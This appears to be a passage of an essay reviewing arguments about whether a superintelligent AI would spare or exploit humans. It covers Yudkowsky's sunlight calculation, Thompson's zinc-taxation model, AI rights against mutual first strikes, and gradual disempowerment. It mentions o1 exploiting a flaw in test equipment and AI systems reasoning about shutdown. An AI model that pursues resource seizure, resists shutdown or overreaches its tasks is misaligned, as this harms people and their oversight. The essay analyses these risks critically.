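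Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, applies this reasoning to the whole planet. He disagrees with optimists who say a superintelligence would leave Earth alone because the solar system has so much else to offer. He calculates that Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light, so a system that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose only that much by leaving a gap for Earth. But the same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77, and Arnault doesn't give $77 to everyone who asks. People couldn't expect to buy the sunlight either, since a superintelligence could presumably use it to make at least as much of what it wanted as they could.

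This assumes a system that always seeks more energy. Yudkowsky expects one because companies profit from AI that doesn't give up. In a 2024 security test, OpenAI's o1 model had to break into a program that had failed to start. It found a flaw in the test equipment, restarted the program and retrieved the answer. This is evidence of persistence at a task, not of a drive for unlimited resources. The chess program Stockfish contests every pawn, but it stops when the game is over. Yudkowsky replies that a system with many goals probably has at least one that it could always achieve slightly better with more energy, and that even a system that avoids effort might build a harder-working one to reduce its own work. Both claims are plausible, but neither follows from the o1 case.

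### Whether a selfish system would leave people something

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), the economist Henry Thompson argues that even a system that was stronger than people and cared nothing for them would usually not take everything. His example is a system that wants zinc, which people own. As long as governments can punish theft at a reasonable cost, the system buys the zinc. If it is too strong to punish but has rivals, it limits its demands so that people don't move their work to a rival that takes less.

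If people can't escape, Thompson expects the system to behave like a dictator who taxes people but leaves them enough to keep working. Let *S* be what it gets in the first year if it takes everything, and *s* what it gets each year after that, when people have little reason to produce. Let *T* be the yearly yield of a tax, and δ the value it puts on a gain next year relative to the same gain now. It prefers to tax if

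$$\delta\,(S - s) \ge S - T$$

Suppose a system can get 100 tonnes of zinc this year and 10 a year afterwards by taking everything, or 40 tonnes every year by taxing people. It will choose the tax as long as it values a tonne of zinc next year at least two thirds as much as a tonne this year. Thompson expects a machine with no natural lifespan to be at least that patient. He warns against a proposal to make AI safer by training it to care only about the near future, because a powerful system trained that way would have more reason to take everything at once.

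Thompson also considers a system with only one chance to take anything. People could produce just enough to live on, leaving nothing worth stealing. The system would then have to pay in advance for any zinc it wanted them to mine. He thinks people face the worst outcome only if the system is impatient and they can neither punish it nor escape from it.

These results depend on people being the best available source of zinc. If the system could replace them with machines that produced 50 tonnes a year, taking everything would bring in 100 tonnes and then 50 a year. That beats a tax of 40 tonnes a year, however patient the system is. Thompson defends his assumption in a footnote by appealing to comparative advantage, arguing that the system would rather spend its computing power on something like interstellar engineering than on zinc. This argument accounts for the system's computing time, but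 not for the land and energy that people use.

Some of the outcomes he counts as avoiding catastrophe are also very bad. He accepts that the system might enslave people, and adds only that a patient owner would keep its slaves healthy if that were profitable. If a self-sufficient system had no use for anything people owned but its pollution harmed them, he suggests they could pay it to pollute less, though it is hard to see what they could pay with. His argument works best for systems that still need the tens of millions of workers Cotra describes.

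In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that people and AI systems with different goals would each have reason to strike first. People could switch a system off at any time, and the system would know it. Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems own property, make contracts and sue, so that both sides would lose future trade by fighting. A promise not to switch a system off would be less convincing, since people might gain by breaking it.

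The protection is only as strong as the system's gain from trade, which Restrepo's model suggests would shrink almost to nothing. Such rights should therefore work better for systems close to human ability than for a superintelligence. They would also let AI systems save money and bid for the land people live on. Hanson has also suggested that AI systems might respect human property because they needed the same laws to deal with each other. That could help, but many colonists kept strict property laws among themselves while taking land from the people already living there.

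### Losing influence without a conflict

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose their say over the future even if no AI system ever attacked them. They think economies, governments and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because all three needed people to take part. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and a culture needs people to pass on its ideas. If AI could fill these roles more cheaply, the pressure to serve people would weaken.

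Individual income taxes and payroll taxes, which fall mostly on wages, provide more than four fifths of American federal revenue, so the government would lose revenue if its people were too sick or badly educated to work. If nearly all revenue came from companies that ran AI, the government would have more reason to look after data centres than schools. Political scientists have noticed something similar in countries that rely on oil revenue, where rulers often depend less on their citizens and listen to them less. A government with automated police and soldiers would also have less to fear from a general strike or a mutiny.

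Kulveit and colleagues add that losses in one area could speed up losses in another. Companies that made more money with fewer workers could spend some of it lobbying for looser rules, and AI-written media could make the change seem natural. This could happen without anyone intending it, even if every AI system obeyed its owner, because companies that kept people in charge would fall behind competitors that used AI instead.

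But influence doesn't depend only on being needed. Pensioners do little paid work and still have great political power in many democracies, because they vote. Norway has large oil revenues and remains a democracy, probably because its democratic institutions were already strong when it found the oil. This suggests that people could keep their influence if they secured it before losing their economic importance. Keeping it for centuries would be harder, since the laws protecting them would depend on governments that no longer needed their work. Pensioners are also an imperfect comparison, because the economy still needs the work of their children and grandchildren.

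### Unnecessary and unwanted

A superintelligence could look after people without needing their labour, goods or advice if their welfare was one of its goals, just as parents feed a newborn baby who contributes nothing to the family's income. People could even be the main reason it did anything. Work would then matter to people for the money and respect it brought them, and a system that cared about them would have to consider both.

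Keeping people alive would also take little energy. Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion bodies need about 800 gigawatts, less than a two-hundred-thousandth of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Growing food takes far more, but still only a small part of that sunlight. He therefore argues that the size of the solar system makes little difference to whether a system would keep people alive. A system that wanted people to live could support them with Earth's resources alone, and without that goal it would have no reason to give up even a small amount of energy.

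We couldn't infer which kind of system it would be from its ability alone. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If a programmer reversed the goal of a strong chess program, the same search would make it very good at losing. Legg and Hutter's formula likewise doesn't specify what an agent is rewarded for.

Whether a superintelligent system cared about people would depend on how its developers had trained it and what it had learned from the training. Some philosophers argue that a sufficiently intelligent being would discover that it ought to treat people well. But even if there are moral facts to discover, the being might know them and not act on them, as people sometimes do.

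Training might give AI systems some concern for people, since the systems learn from human writing and companies reward them for being helpful. Christiano has argued that even very slight concern might be enough for a system to spare people, because doing so would use so little of its resources. On Yudkowsky's figures, a system would leave the gap for Earth's sunlight if it valued human survival at more than about half a billionth of its resources. A system with no concern for people would have no such reason to leave it.

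A system that cared slightly about people might also treat them in ways they wouldn't like. People who love dogs liked flat faces, so they bred pugs that struggle to breathe. A system might similarly change people to suit its own taste, or keep them safe and well fed but never let them make an important decision. Its concern would be good for people only if it included what they wanted for themselves.
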